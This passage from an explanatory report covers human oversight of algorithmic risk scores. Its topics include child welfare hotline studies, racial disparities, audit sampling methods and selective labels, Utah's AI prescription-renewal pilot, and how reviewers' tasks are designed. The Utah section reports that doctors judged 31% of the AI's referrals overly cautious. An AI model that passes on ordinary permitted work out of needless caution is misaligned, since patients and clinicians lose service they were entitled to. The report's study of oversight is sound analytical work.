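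Unreliable times in the older records weaken the study's design. Haim and Vaithianathan had about 130,000 records from before and after the tool arrived, but they couldn't tell which of the older meetings had been in the morning, so they couldn't check whether the difference between mornings and afternoons had changed. Their main analyses use only 6,845 records.

After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average scores were the same. A tool that reduces investigations would produce the opposite pattern. Morning and afternoon cases also differed in other ways, including who called and what they alleged. The statistical adjustments may not fully remove these differences, so the study can't establish how much effect the score itself had.

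### What screening teams said about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports, which researchers recorded in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use a new risk score. These teams first discussed the family and reached a view, then looked up the score and made a final decision.

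When the score agreed with their view, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. Ignoring them was partly reasonable, because predicted risk differed little between middle scores. As in Grimon and Mills' trial, the workers discussed only the score from 1 to 20, not the percentage risk displayed with it.

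When workers disagreed with the score, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old events, or to single facts such as a parent's drinking, and missed the context. In one case, a team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems. Some explanations were mistaken. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this model didn't use criminal records.

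Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a report about a child with cuts that might have been scratches. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, the workers alerted the colleagues handling that report and proposed a joint investigation.

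Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly related. Eiermann and colleagues take this as further evidence that the score rarely changed minds. However, scores and decisions were also almost unrelated in Grimon and Mills' trial, where children's health seems to have improved. The transcripts also can't show when a score changed a worker's thinking but the worker didn't say so.

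### Why the results differ

The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team heard the caller's account, saw the score and then discussed what to do. In Douglas County, the team had already formed a view when it saw the score, and may have been inclined to defend it.

The studies also measured different things. A score can improve decisions without changing how many reports a team investigates, if the team investigates a child who is in danger instead of one who is safe. Grimon and Mills could detect such swaps because they had hospital records. Haim and Vaithianathan mainly measured the decisions, so they would not have detected a swap between two children with similar scores.

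Changing decisions about a few children might have been enough to produce most of the trial's benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score kept about 20 children out of the top 1% of the harm index, where children were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. If those 20 would otherwise have been 5 standard deviations above average, they would account for most of the average improvement of 0.05. They are slightly less than 1% of the children in the group with scores, while the two changed decisions in Douglas County are about 1% of the 207 reports and a larger share of those for which the team had a score. The two findings are therefore compatible, but chance differences among a few children with many hospital visits could also have produced much of the benefit in the trial.

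The wider Douglas County trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, was inconclusive. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted it, and families who came back to the hotline could switch between the groups.

Effects may also fade as a tool becomes routine. In Grimon and Mills' trial, children who entered in the first three quarters of the sample benefited by similar amounts, but those who entered last did not benefit. Grimon and Mills attribute this to the short time left to observe hospital visits, which is plausible, but the data don't rule out a real decline.

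Some of the researchers have ties to the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the tools used in Allegheny County and in Grimon and Mills' trial, and the Douglas County tool came from the same research centre. Grimon and Mills' study is part of a research programme that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the tool's developers handled the random assignment. Eiermann and colleagues did not help build the Douglas County tool. These ties are a reason to want independent replication, but they don't reliably predict the results, since Vaithianathan's own study found only small effects.

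### Racial disparities

About 13% of people in Allegheny County are Black, but half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. Call workers also investigate a larger share of those reports than of other reports. Whether the risk score widens or narrows this gap depends on the comparison used.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in the tool's first two years with those the score alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the faulty scores made the same comparison and found that workers screened in 62% of cases with Black children and 53% of others, while the score alone would have screened in 66% and 51%.

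Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared workers before and after the tool arrived. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, excluding abuse allegations that state law requires the county to investigate. The table shows each study's gap in percentage points.

| Study | Workers without the score | Workers with the score | Score alone |
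|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | – | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | – | 9 | 20 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 11 | 8 | – |

The studies used different samples, but together they suggest that the gap was smallest when workers had the score and largest when the score alone determined the decision. A model that would widen the gap if used alone can therefore still narrow it when workers use it as advice. In interviews with Cheng and colleagues, workers said they looked at the whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the score's weaknesses.

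The rule for the highest scores seems to have narrowed the racial gap most. Workers need a supervisor's approval to close reports that score 18 or above, which leaves less room for personal judgment. The gap for these reports fell by 6 percentage points, or 65%, and this reduction lasted even though the overall gap later grew back somewhat. The rule mainly increased investigations, so the gap for these reports may have narrowed largely because workers investigated more white families.

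Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated that the racial gap in how often children entered foster care within three months of a report fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half, relative to the gap for the abuse reports that the county always investigates. This estimate is less certain than the one for screening.

A smaller gap would be a poor result if workers achieved it by making more mistakes, so Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated two kinds of error as shares of all reports.

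| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a child in foster care within six months: white | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Closed, then a child in foster care within six months: Black | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed: white | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed: Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All four rates fell. Among the abuse reports that the tool couldn't affect, the share with no confirmed allegation rose over the same period, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the last two rows. But the measures in those rows both depend on decisions by the same agency. An earlier evaluation for the county was less favourable. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that accuracy improved for the children the county investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it didn't. The gap in investigations narrowed, but racial differences in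 accuracy may have widened.

The randomised trials provide less evidence about race. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Grimon and Mills' sample included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, and this gap nearly disappeared among teams with access. However, some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

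Access to the score also seemed to reduce harm most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A highly significant result in an earlier version of the paper came from a software error. Basing decisions on the model alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without the score, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

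### The case against the scores

Critics of these tools object first that the models predict foster care placement, which depends on decisions by an investigator, a supervisor and usually a judge. A model trained on placements therefore reflects how the system has treated families in the past. If officials have been too quick to remove children from certain families, similar families will get higher scores. Placement data can also miss maltreatment, because a family whose report the agency closed is much less likely to lose a child, whatever happened at home.

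Allegheny County dropped one such proxy, the chance that someone would report the child again, from later versions of its tool. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it did so because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a hostile neighbour or a former partner can report a family many times.

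Another objection is that the county has more data on poor families than on richer ones. A parent who goes to a public clinic for drug treatment, receives food aid or spends a night in jail appears in the county's records, while a richer parent with the same drug problem can pay for a private clinic and stay out of them. The model can therefore detect danger more easily in poor families, and any error in their records counts against them. The county stopped using public assistance as a predictor in 2018, but the tool still uses records from courts, jails and other county services.

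Critics also argue that investigations themselves harm families. Officials question the parents and children, and may speak to teachers and relatives. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a confirmed allegation after a formal investigation usually puts the parent on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs. Cheng and colleagues quote the Allegheny tool's own documentation, which says that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families". The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a campaign group, argues that placing a child in foster care is often a form of maltreatment, partly because abuse is common there. On this view, the extra placements in Northampton County could be a harm caused by the score.

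Families also have little chance to object. An Associated Press investigation found that Allegheny County does not let parents or their lawyers know the score. Other critics fear that a county short of money will one day let the model decide alone. Some reject the debate about accuracy because it does not address poverty or racism.

### The replies

Grimon and Mills call placement one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data, though defenders of the tools don't claim it is a perfect measure. In Allegheny County, investigators don't see the score, so a high score can't directly influence their decision to remove a child. It can still affect removals indirectly, because a family that is investigated becomes more likely to lose a child.

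The best reply to the objection about placement comes from hospital records, because the agency doesn't decide which children are treated for injuries. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes a 2020 study by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues. They calculated scores for 83,311 reports about 47,305 children in Allegheny County, all made before the tool was in use, and linked the children to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children with higher scores were more likely to have been treated for injuries. The tool's developers had made a similar comparison in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

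Grimon and Mills found the same pattern in their control group, where the teams never saw the score. The pattern also held within racial, gender and income groups. The scores therefore reflect harm to children, and not only the agency's past behaviour. But poor children may have more accidents for reasons unrelated to abuse, such as unsafe housing, and an investigation may not be able to prevent the injuries that a score predicts.

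Poor families may get higher risk scores partly because their children are in more danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty itself causes maltreatment. If so, the scores are less biased than they look, but money or housing might help these families more than an investigation would.

Defenders also point to how screening works without a score. Allegheny County argued in an interview with Statecraft that staff have to choose among about 15,000 reports, often from a short account by someone who doesn't know the full story, and that people find it hard to think in terms of risk. Before the tool, the county gave workers little guidance on how to use the family histories in its databases and couldn't tell whether workers had looked at them. Without the score, workers would therefore still use most of the same records, but each would weigh them differently. After the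 county introduced the tool, the racial gap varied less from one worker to another.

### Tools that agencies dropped, and federal support

Some agencies have abandoned predictive tools. Cheng and colleagues report that Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped software from private companies after short trials because it made too many errors and nobody outside the companies could see how it worked. Los Angeles later began introducing a new model from the designers of the Allegheny tool. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite that decision as an example of concern about bias holding back adoption.

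The federal government now favours predictive models. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees federal child welfare programmes, made the case for them in a March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. ACF criticises the questionnaires that most agencies fill in by hand as slow, prone to human error and poor at prediction. It argues that predictive models are more accurate and consistent and take far less work, because they use data that agencies already hold.

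The brief recommends or suggests such models for seven purposes, from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers. The trials in Colorado and Northampton County provide evidence on only two of them, screening reports and supervising investigations. The brief also cites trials and other studies as evidence that the tools could improve safety, reduce disparities and save workers' time. The evidence on safety is promising but limited, and the evidence on disparities comes mostly from one county. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how long the teams discussed each report.

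## Auditing the model and the reviewers

A trial can show whether a risk score helped in one county for a year or two. An agency that keeps using the score also needs to know how often the score and its own staff are wrong. An auditor reads a sample of reports to estimate how often the whole process goes wrong, sometimes long after the decisions have taken effect. A hotline supervisor who reads a report before approving its closure is trying to decide that one case correctly, so this review doesn't provide an overall error rate.

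### Why appeals and overrides mislead

Appeals and overrides point to possible errors, but they aren't a representative sample of decisions because people choose which cases to appeal or override. Users can appeal when their posts are removed, but they rarely report their own harmful posts, so their appeals rarely reveal posts that were wrongly left up. Overrides reveal only the errors that a reviewer noticed. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, checking only the disagreements would miss the 30 errors that the radiologist and the model shared.

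A random sample avoids this problem because every case has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained. The auditor should also judge each case without seeing the model's answer. Otherwise a wrong answer could mislead the auditor, as wrong suggestions misled radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and an auditor who can see its answers accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the auditor will report an error rate of 2%.

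### How many cases to check

If the true error rate is *p* and the auditor checks *n* random cases, the estimate will usually (95% of the time) fall within this margin of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Rearranging gives the number of cases needed:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

For an error rate near 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The total number of cases hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 1,500 is about right for both a large hospital and a platform with a billion posts.

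If an audit finds no errors in a random sample of *n* cases, it rules out only error rates above roughly 3/*n*. For example, a sample of 300 cases with no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Measuring sensitivity takes even more work when violations are rare. If 1% of posts break a rule, 1,500 random posts will include only about 15 violations. A model that caught 12 of them could have a true sensitivity from about 52% to 96%.

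### Checking more where errors matter most

Auditors can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling some groups more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a platform has left up a million posts. Its model gave 50,000 of them a middling score and the rest a low score, and auditors read 1,000 posts from each group.

| Score | Posts left up | Audited | Violations found | Posts that each audited post represents | Estimated violations |
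|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 950 | 1,900 |
| Middling | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 102 | – | 6,900 |

Violations make up 5.1% of the audited posts but, after weighting, an estimated 0.69% of all posts left up. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have included about 100 middling posts, perhaps 10 of them violations, too few to learn which kinds of post the model gets wrong.

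The auditors can't skip the low-scoring posts, because they contain the model's confident errors. The estimate for that group is also very uncertain. Two violations in a sample of 1,000 posts are compatible with a total of about 200 to 7,000 violations in the group.

A hotline could use the same method to check more of the reports about infants, and a hospital could check more of the patients it sent home with chest pain. Mistakes in these groups are more likely to be fatal, even if they are no more common than elsewhere.

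### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor can usually judge a post by reading it, but a closed hotline report is harder to judge because the file doesn't show what happened to the child afterwards. This is the selective labels problem. The agency learns what was happening at home only if it investigates, a hospital may never find out what was wrong with a patient it sent home untested, and a platform has no verdict on posts that nobody reviewed.

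The problem affects both training and auditing. Let *X* be the recorded facts, *Y* the outcome and *D* the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain in their work on expert consistency that a model trained on investigated reports estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the risk among investigated reports with those facts. But the agency needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the risk among all reports with those facts.

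Missing outcomes can substantially change an audit's result. Suppose an agency investigates 400 of 1,000 reports and finds 80 children in danger. If 1% of the 600 reports closed without investigation also involve a child in danger, the agency has found 80 of 86 such children, or 93%. If 10% do, it has found 80 of 140, or 57%, but its records would look the same in both cases.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

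One remedy is to use records from outside the agency, such as the hospital visits in Grimon and Mills' trial. This assumes that serious harm leads to a hospital visit and that researchers can match the records to the right child. Neglect may leave no injury to treat, and a child whose family moves to another state will look safe. An investigation may also prevent an injury, so the injury rate among investigated children can understate how much danger they were in.

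Statisticians can also give extra weight to the investigated reports that most resemble the closed ones. If the agency investigates one in 20 reports of a certain kind, each of those investigations can stand for 20 reports. This method assumes that every kind of report has some real chance of being investigated, which is called positivity. It also assumes that workers did not use information missing from the records, such as the caller's tone, to choose which of the 20 to investigate.

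Another approach compares lenient reviewers with strict ones. For example, two call workers might each handle 1,000 similar reports. The lenient one investigates 300 and finds 90 children in danger, while the strict one investigates 500 and finds 110. The 200 extra investigations found 20 more children, so about 10% of the reports that only the lenient worker would close involve real danger. The comparison assumes that the strict worker would investigate everything the lenient one would, and that both workers receive the same mix of reports. In Allegheny County, different kinds of calls come in at different times, so the mix depends on a worker's shifts. The comparison also can't be used to estimate how many of the 500 reports that both workers would close involve real danger.

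The remedy that requires the fewest assumptions is to take a random sample of closed cases and find out what happened. A platform can do this easily. A hospital can telephone a random sample of the patients it discharged. A hotline would have to investigate families without good grounds for suspicion, which is hard to justify because investigations are intrusive. It could instead have a second team reread a random sample of closed reports, but that would show only whether workers agree, not whether the children were safe.

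### Using experts' decisions where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the experts' decision as the right answer on cases where experts nearly always agree, and using the recorded outcome on the rest. If call workers never investigate a certain kind of report, it has no recorded outcomes to give extra weight to, but the workers' agreement may be informative.

Usually only one worker assesses each report, so the researchers can't directly observe whether workers agree. Instead, they train a model to predict whether a worker would investigate. If the model is calibrated and gives a probability above 95% or below 5%, workers made the same decision on at least 95% of such reports.

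That could still reflect one person's habits, for example if a single night-shift worker takes most calls of a certain kind. To check, the researchers calculate how the prediction would move if they gave one worker's past decisions slightly more weight:

influence of a worker = (change in predicted probability / small increase in weight) / number of that worker's cases

They treat the workers as consistent if every worker's influence is negligible. They also do so if the influence is spread across several workers and mostly pushes towards the predicted decision. The final model then learns from these labels:

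label = experts' decision, if experts are consistent on such cases

label = recorded outcome, otherwise

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are on average at least as close to the truth as the recorded outcomes if, on cases where the experts agree with one another, they are right at least as often as the recorded outcomes. They tested the method on emergency patients' vital signs, with simulated needs and 20 simulated triage experts. A model trained on the combined labels had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for recorded outcomes alone and at most 0.55 for experts' decisions alone. But when all 20 experts refused priority to every woman, the model learned their bias and its AUC fell to 0.60.

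The researchers then used 46,544 reports that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014, before it had a screening tool. The recorded outcome was foster placement within two years. To see whether the combined labels captured other kinds of risk, they checked whether the investigator confirmed the allegation and whether the agency offered services to the family, two outcomes not used to train any model.

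In the highest-scoring quarter of investigated reports, a model trained on the combined labels identified more confirmed allegations and more families offered services than a model trained on placement alone, and it did about as well on placement. A model trained only on workers' decisions did much worse on placement. The share of top-scoring reports that involved a Black child was similar for the first two models, at 50.0% with the combined labels and 48.8% with placement alone.

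These results suggest that call workers recognise risks that a placement model misses, but the results cover only reports that the county investigated. The method also fills gaps in the data with the decisions that an audit is supposed to check, and the data can't show whether workers who agree are right. The method may help to train a better model, but an agency can't use it to find out how many children its workers miss.

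### Measuring what users see

Platforms can sample far more freely than hotlines. A platform can estimate how often users see hate speech, as Facebook does, by sampling views instead of posts. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Human reviewers label the sampled content, and the estimate is the share of views they label as violations.

Because violations are so rare, the samples have to be large. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 views if the platform picks them at random. It needs fewer if it samples more heavily from content that a model scores as risky and then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling.

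Small labelling errors also matter a lot. Suppose the true rate is 0.10%, and reviewers recognise 90% of violations but wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000. The estimate will be

0.10% × 0.9 + 99.9% × 0.001 = 0.19%

which is almost double the true rate. Having a second reviewer check every apparent violation would remove most of the false ones at little cost, because there are few to check.

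A platform could reach a rate of zero by removing everything, so a low rate doesn't prove that moderation is accurate. Auditors need a separate random sample of removed posts to learn how many removals are wrong.

### Silent trials and monitoring in hospitals

Before anyone relies on a new model, a hospital can run it silently. The model scores patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores, so the scores can't influence treatment. The hospital later compares them with patients' outcomes. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial shows whether live data reach the model in the right form. But doctors still decide whom to test, so a silent trial doesn't solve the selective labels problem.

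Monitoring is harder once clinicians can see the scores, because an alarm that leads to successful early treatment will look false in the records. If a hospital retrained its model on those records, the model could stop flagging the kinds of patients its alarms had helped most.

Some checks don't require outcomes. A hospital can track the share of patients that the model flags, because a rise like the one in Aberdeen may mean that new equipment has affected the scores. It can also recalculate some scores from the original records. Only 22% of the scores displayed at Allegheny County's hotline during the glitch were right, so recalculating three random scores would have had about a 99% chance of finding a mismatch. Some mismatches had other causes, but routine recalculation would probably have exposed the glitch much sooner.

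### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions with less and less review by doctors. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, including antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances. The AI verifies the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either approves a supply of 30 to 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

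| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills would provide little evidence about antidepressants.

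Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would only rule out error rates above about 1.2%. In Phase 3, the number of reviews matters more than the percentage. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and doctors checked 5% of them, finding no serious errors in those 50 would still leave room for an error rate as high as about 6%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the first five months, all from Phase 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time, and either the first or a second doctor agreed 97% of the time. When the AI referred cases to a doctor, the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

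The 97% agreement rate is flattering because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor a random sample of the approved renewals. The doctors worked with Doctronic and relied on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it hadn't asked about. They apparently also knew the AI's decision when they judged each case, because their task was to approve or reject its renewals. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

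State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a sensible benchmark, but equal rates can hide different kinds of error. Two doctors might disagree about a borderline case, while the AI might overlook a dangerous drug interaction. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives more detail on the disagreements in a status update from about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the risk in each one, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

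Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results will be a weaker guide to how the adjusted system performs, and the count of checked renewals should arguably start again.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, objecting that the state had not consulted it. The board warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. Checking renewals one at a time could miss this harm, because each renewal might look reasonable alone. The agreement does limit how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) stressed that the AI must show consistent safety in Phase 1 before Phase 2 begins.

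Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state continued to expand the programme in October, adding three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

### Checking the reviewers

An agency can also use a model trained on past decisions to audit its staff. The model can find pairs of reports with nearly the same recorded facts where one worker investigated and another did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues' influence measure can pick out individual reviewers. In one simulation, one expert assessed 95% of the female patients and refused priority to all of them. The measure showed that this expert disagreed with the others and was the main influence on the predictions for women.

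A reviewer whose decisions differ from the others' may be the only one who is right, and reviewers who disagree with a model may also be right. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare a model that predicts workers' decisions with one that predicts recorded outcomes, and show that each kind of disagreement has more than one possible explanation.

| Workers' decisions | Outcome model | If the workers are wrong | If the model is wrong |
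|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always close the report | Predicts high risk | They overlook a real danger | It has no outcomes for such reports and is extrapolating |
| Investigate some and close others | Confident either way | They are inconsistent | It lacks information from the call |
| Nearly always investigate | Predicts low risk | They overestimate the danger from some families | It predicts foster placement, but the children need help at home |

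Settling this kind of disagreement takes more evidence, such as hospital records or a blind rereading by several colleagues. The test for side information can help with the middle row because it checks whether workers' decisions predict outcomes among reports that have identical model inputs.

An agency can also measure inconsistency without a model by giving the same call recording and family history to two workers, or to the same worker several months apart. If the decisions differ, the facts of the case can't be the reason. Some reports may be so borderline that either decision is defensible, but a family's chance of an investigation then depends on who takes the call.

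## Designing the reviewer's task

Workers may disagree about a report partly because of how the agency set up their work. Managers and software designers choose when a reviewer sees the model's output, what form it takes and how much effort it takes to disagree with the model. Reviewers adapt to these choices, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

Much of the evidence on how hotline workers adapt comes from Allegheny County. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners gave recommendations to the supervisors, who made the final decisions.

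### Judging before or after seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the score first may interpret everything else based on it. Recording a judgment before seeing the score keeps that judgment independent, but people tend to defend a view once they have committed to it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than a design that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

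*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first did not make them better at telling when it was wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Whether reviewers should see the model's opinion before or after forming their own probably depends on how good the model is. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* scored slightly higher when they saw the language model's opinion first, but that model was strong enough that relying on it did little harm. With a weaker model, it would be more valuable for reviewers to form their own opinion first.

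The safety-net alert in Germany's PRAIM study was a compromise, since it appeared only after the radiologist had made a first decision. Recording the first decision also lets an agency calculate how often reviewers changed their minds and how often the change was right, which it can't learn from final decisions alone.

### A number, a band or a flag

Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny County's workers struggled with middle scores, from about 10 to 14, and generally disregarded them. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the inputs. Yet several workers said the score helped them most when they were undecided, and they wanted more help with cases with middle scores.

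One solution is to display the model's output only when it is confident, as PRAIM's software did. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when they saw predictions in the middle range, so hiding such predictions may do little harm. But a worker who sees no flag can't tell a score of 17 from a score of 2, and may wrongly take the missing flag as reassurance. Similarly, bands such as low, medium and high give different labels to two nearly identical families on either side of a cutoff.

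A percentage conveys risk more directly than a score from 1 to 20, but the Colorado teams seem to have ignored the percentages on their screens. An agency that wants workers to use the percentages may have to remove the score.

### What explanation to give

Allegheny County published detailed documents about its tool but told its own workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers experimented instead, betting on what a score would be and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

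Many of the workers' guesses about the score were right, but some were wrong. Workers believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but adding children lowered it. One screener said the allegation made no difference to the score, then saw it rise after adding new allegations. Secrecy also didn't fully prevent manipulation. One worker said they were careful about which allegation types they entered, to avoid raising the score unfairly.

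*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of explanation designed with screeners in a Colorado county. Thirteen screeners then tried four of these explanations on seven invented family histories, each paired with a real caller's account. The table shows how often they called each explanation helpful across 73 case analyses.

| Explanation | Helpful |
|---|---|
| How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
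| Typical facts and outcomes for past children with a given score | 20.5% |
| How the score would change if a fact were different | 16.4% |
| Which factors matter most to the model in general | 0% |

The first explanation resembled the lists of risks and strengths that the screeners already made in meetings. The software also opened with this explanation, which may have helped it. The first version displayed all 400-plus of the model's factors. After complaints, the researchers cut the list to the 10 most influential and merged overlapping factors, such as a child's age and age group.

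The researchers dropped a fifth design, which showed similar past cases, before the test. Screeners objected that agencies discourage them from deciding one family's case by comparing it with another's, because this can repeat old biases. They also worried that people would take the "what if" tool for advice on how to make a child safer, although the model captures only which facts tend to occur together.

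Even a correct list of factors can mislead. In a model that adds up weighted facts, the usual calculation is

contribution = weight × (child's value − average value)

Suppose each past report adds 2 points to the model's raw total, and the average child in the data has five past reports. A child with three gets a contribution of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so the screen shows those three reports as lowering the child's risk score. Zewe (2021) points out in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* that a screener who sees this may stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

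The Sibyl study measured what screeners liked but didn't test whether their decisions improved. The most common reason they gave for trusting the model was that it agreed with them. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant benefit on average. A list of the factors behind a score may be more useful for catching bad inputs. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because of a father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Such a list might also have exposed the county's faulty scores by showing zero past reports for a family that plainly had several.

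### Reasons and approvals

In Allegheny County, closing a report with one of the highest scores required a supervisor's approval and a written reason. The designers wanted to make people pause and collect feedback on mistaken scores. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that writing the reasons was tedious. Some had stopped giving feedback because the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

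A rule like this makes agreeing with the model easier than disagreeing, even when the model is wrong. Workers also knew that analysts discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some supervisors and screeners said they had at times followed a score against their own judgment. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one supervisor said. Investigators complained about some of the resulting visits, but the supervisor couldn't easily explain those decisions because investigators don't see the score.

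Workers may also underestimate this pressure. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched the same person switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough for the mandatory rule to apply.

Approval rules are still useful when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Allegheny County's rule makes it harder to close a report on a child in danger, but it also leads to more investigations. An agency could reduce the pressure to agree with the model by checking whether a sample of overrides was right, instead of counting overrides, and by asking workers for their reasons in a few cases where they agreed with it.

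### One person or a team, and how much time

The Colorado screening teams in the Sibyl study spent five to ten minutes on each report, mostly going over its details, and decided after one or two minutes of discussion. With five people in the room, as in Grimon and Mills' trial, this takes 25 to 50 minutes of staff time per report. Several people can each notice a mistake, but if they talk before forming their own views, they may all adopt the first speaker's.

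Allegheny County formally assigns each report to one screener and one supervisor, but staff work in an open office and discuss surprising scores with whoever is nearby. These conversations help when a colleague knows something relevant, but they can also spread false beliefs about the model. They also mean that a manager may be wrong to assume two people judged a case independently.

Time pressure also affects how people use the model. One Allegheny screener reported following the score more when in a hurry. If that is common, staff will check the score less when an agency introduces a model to save time and then raises caseloads. But longer reviews aren't necessarily better, and each extra minute delays another case.

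### When a model writes the summary

A hotline worker can compare a risk score with the caller's account. If a model has summarized that account, the worker's evidence also depends on a model, and the worker and the model are more likely to make the same mistakes. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing in the summary points to them.

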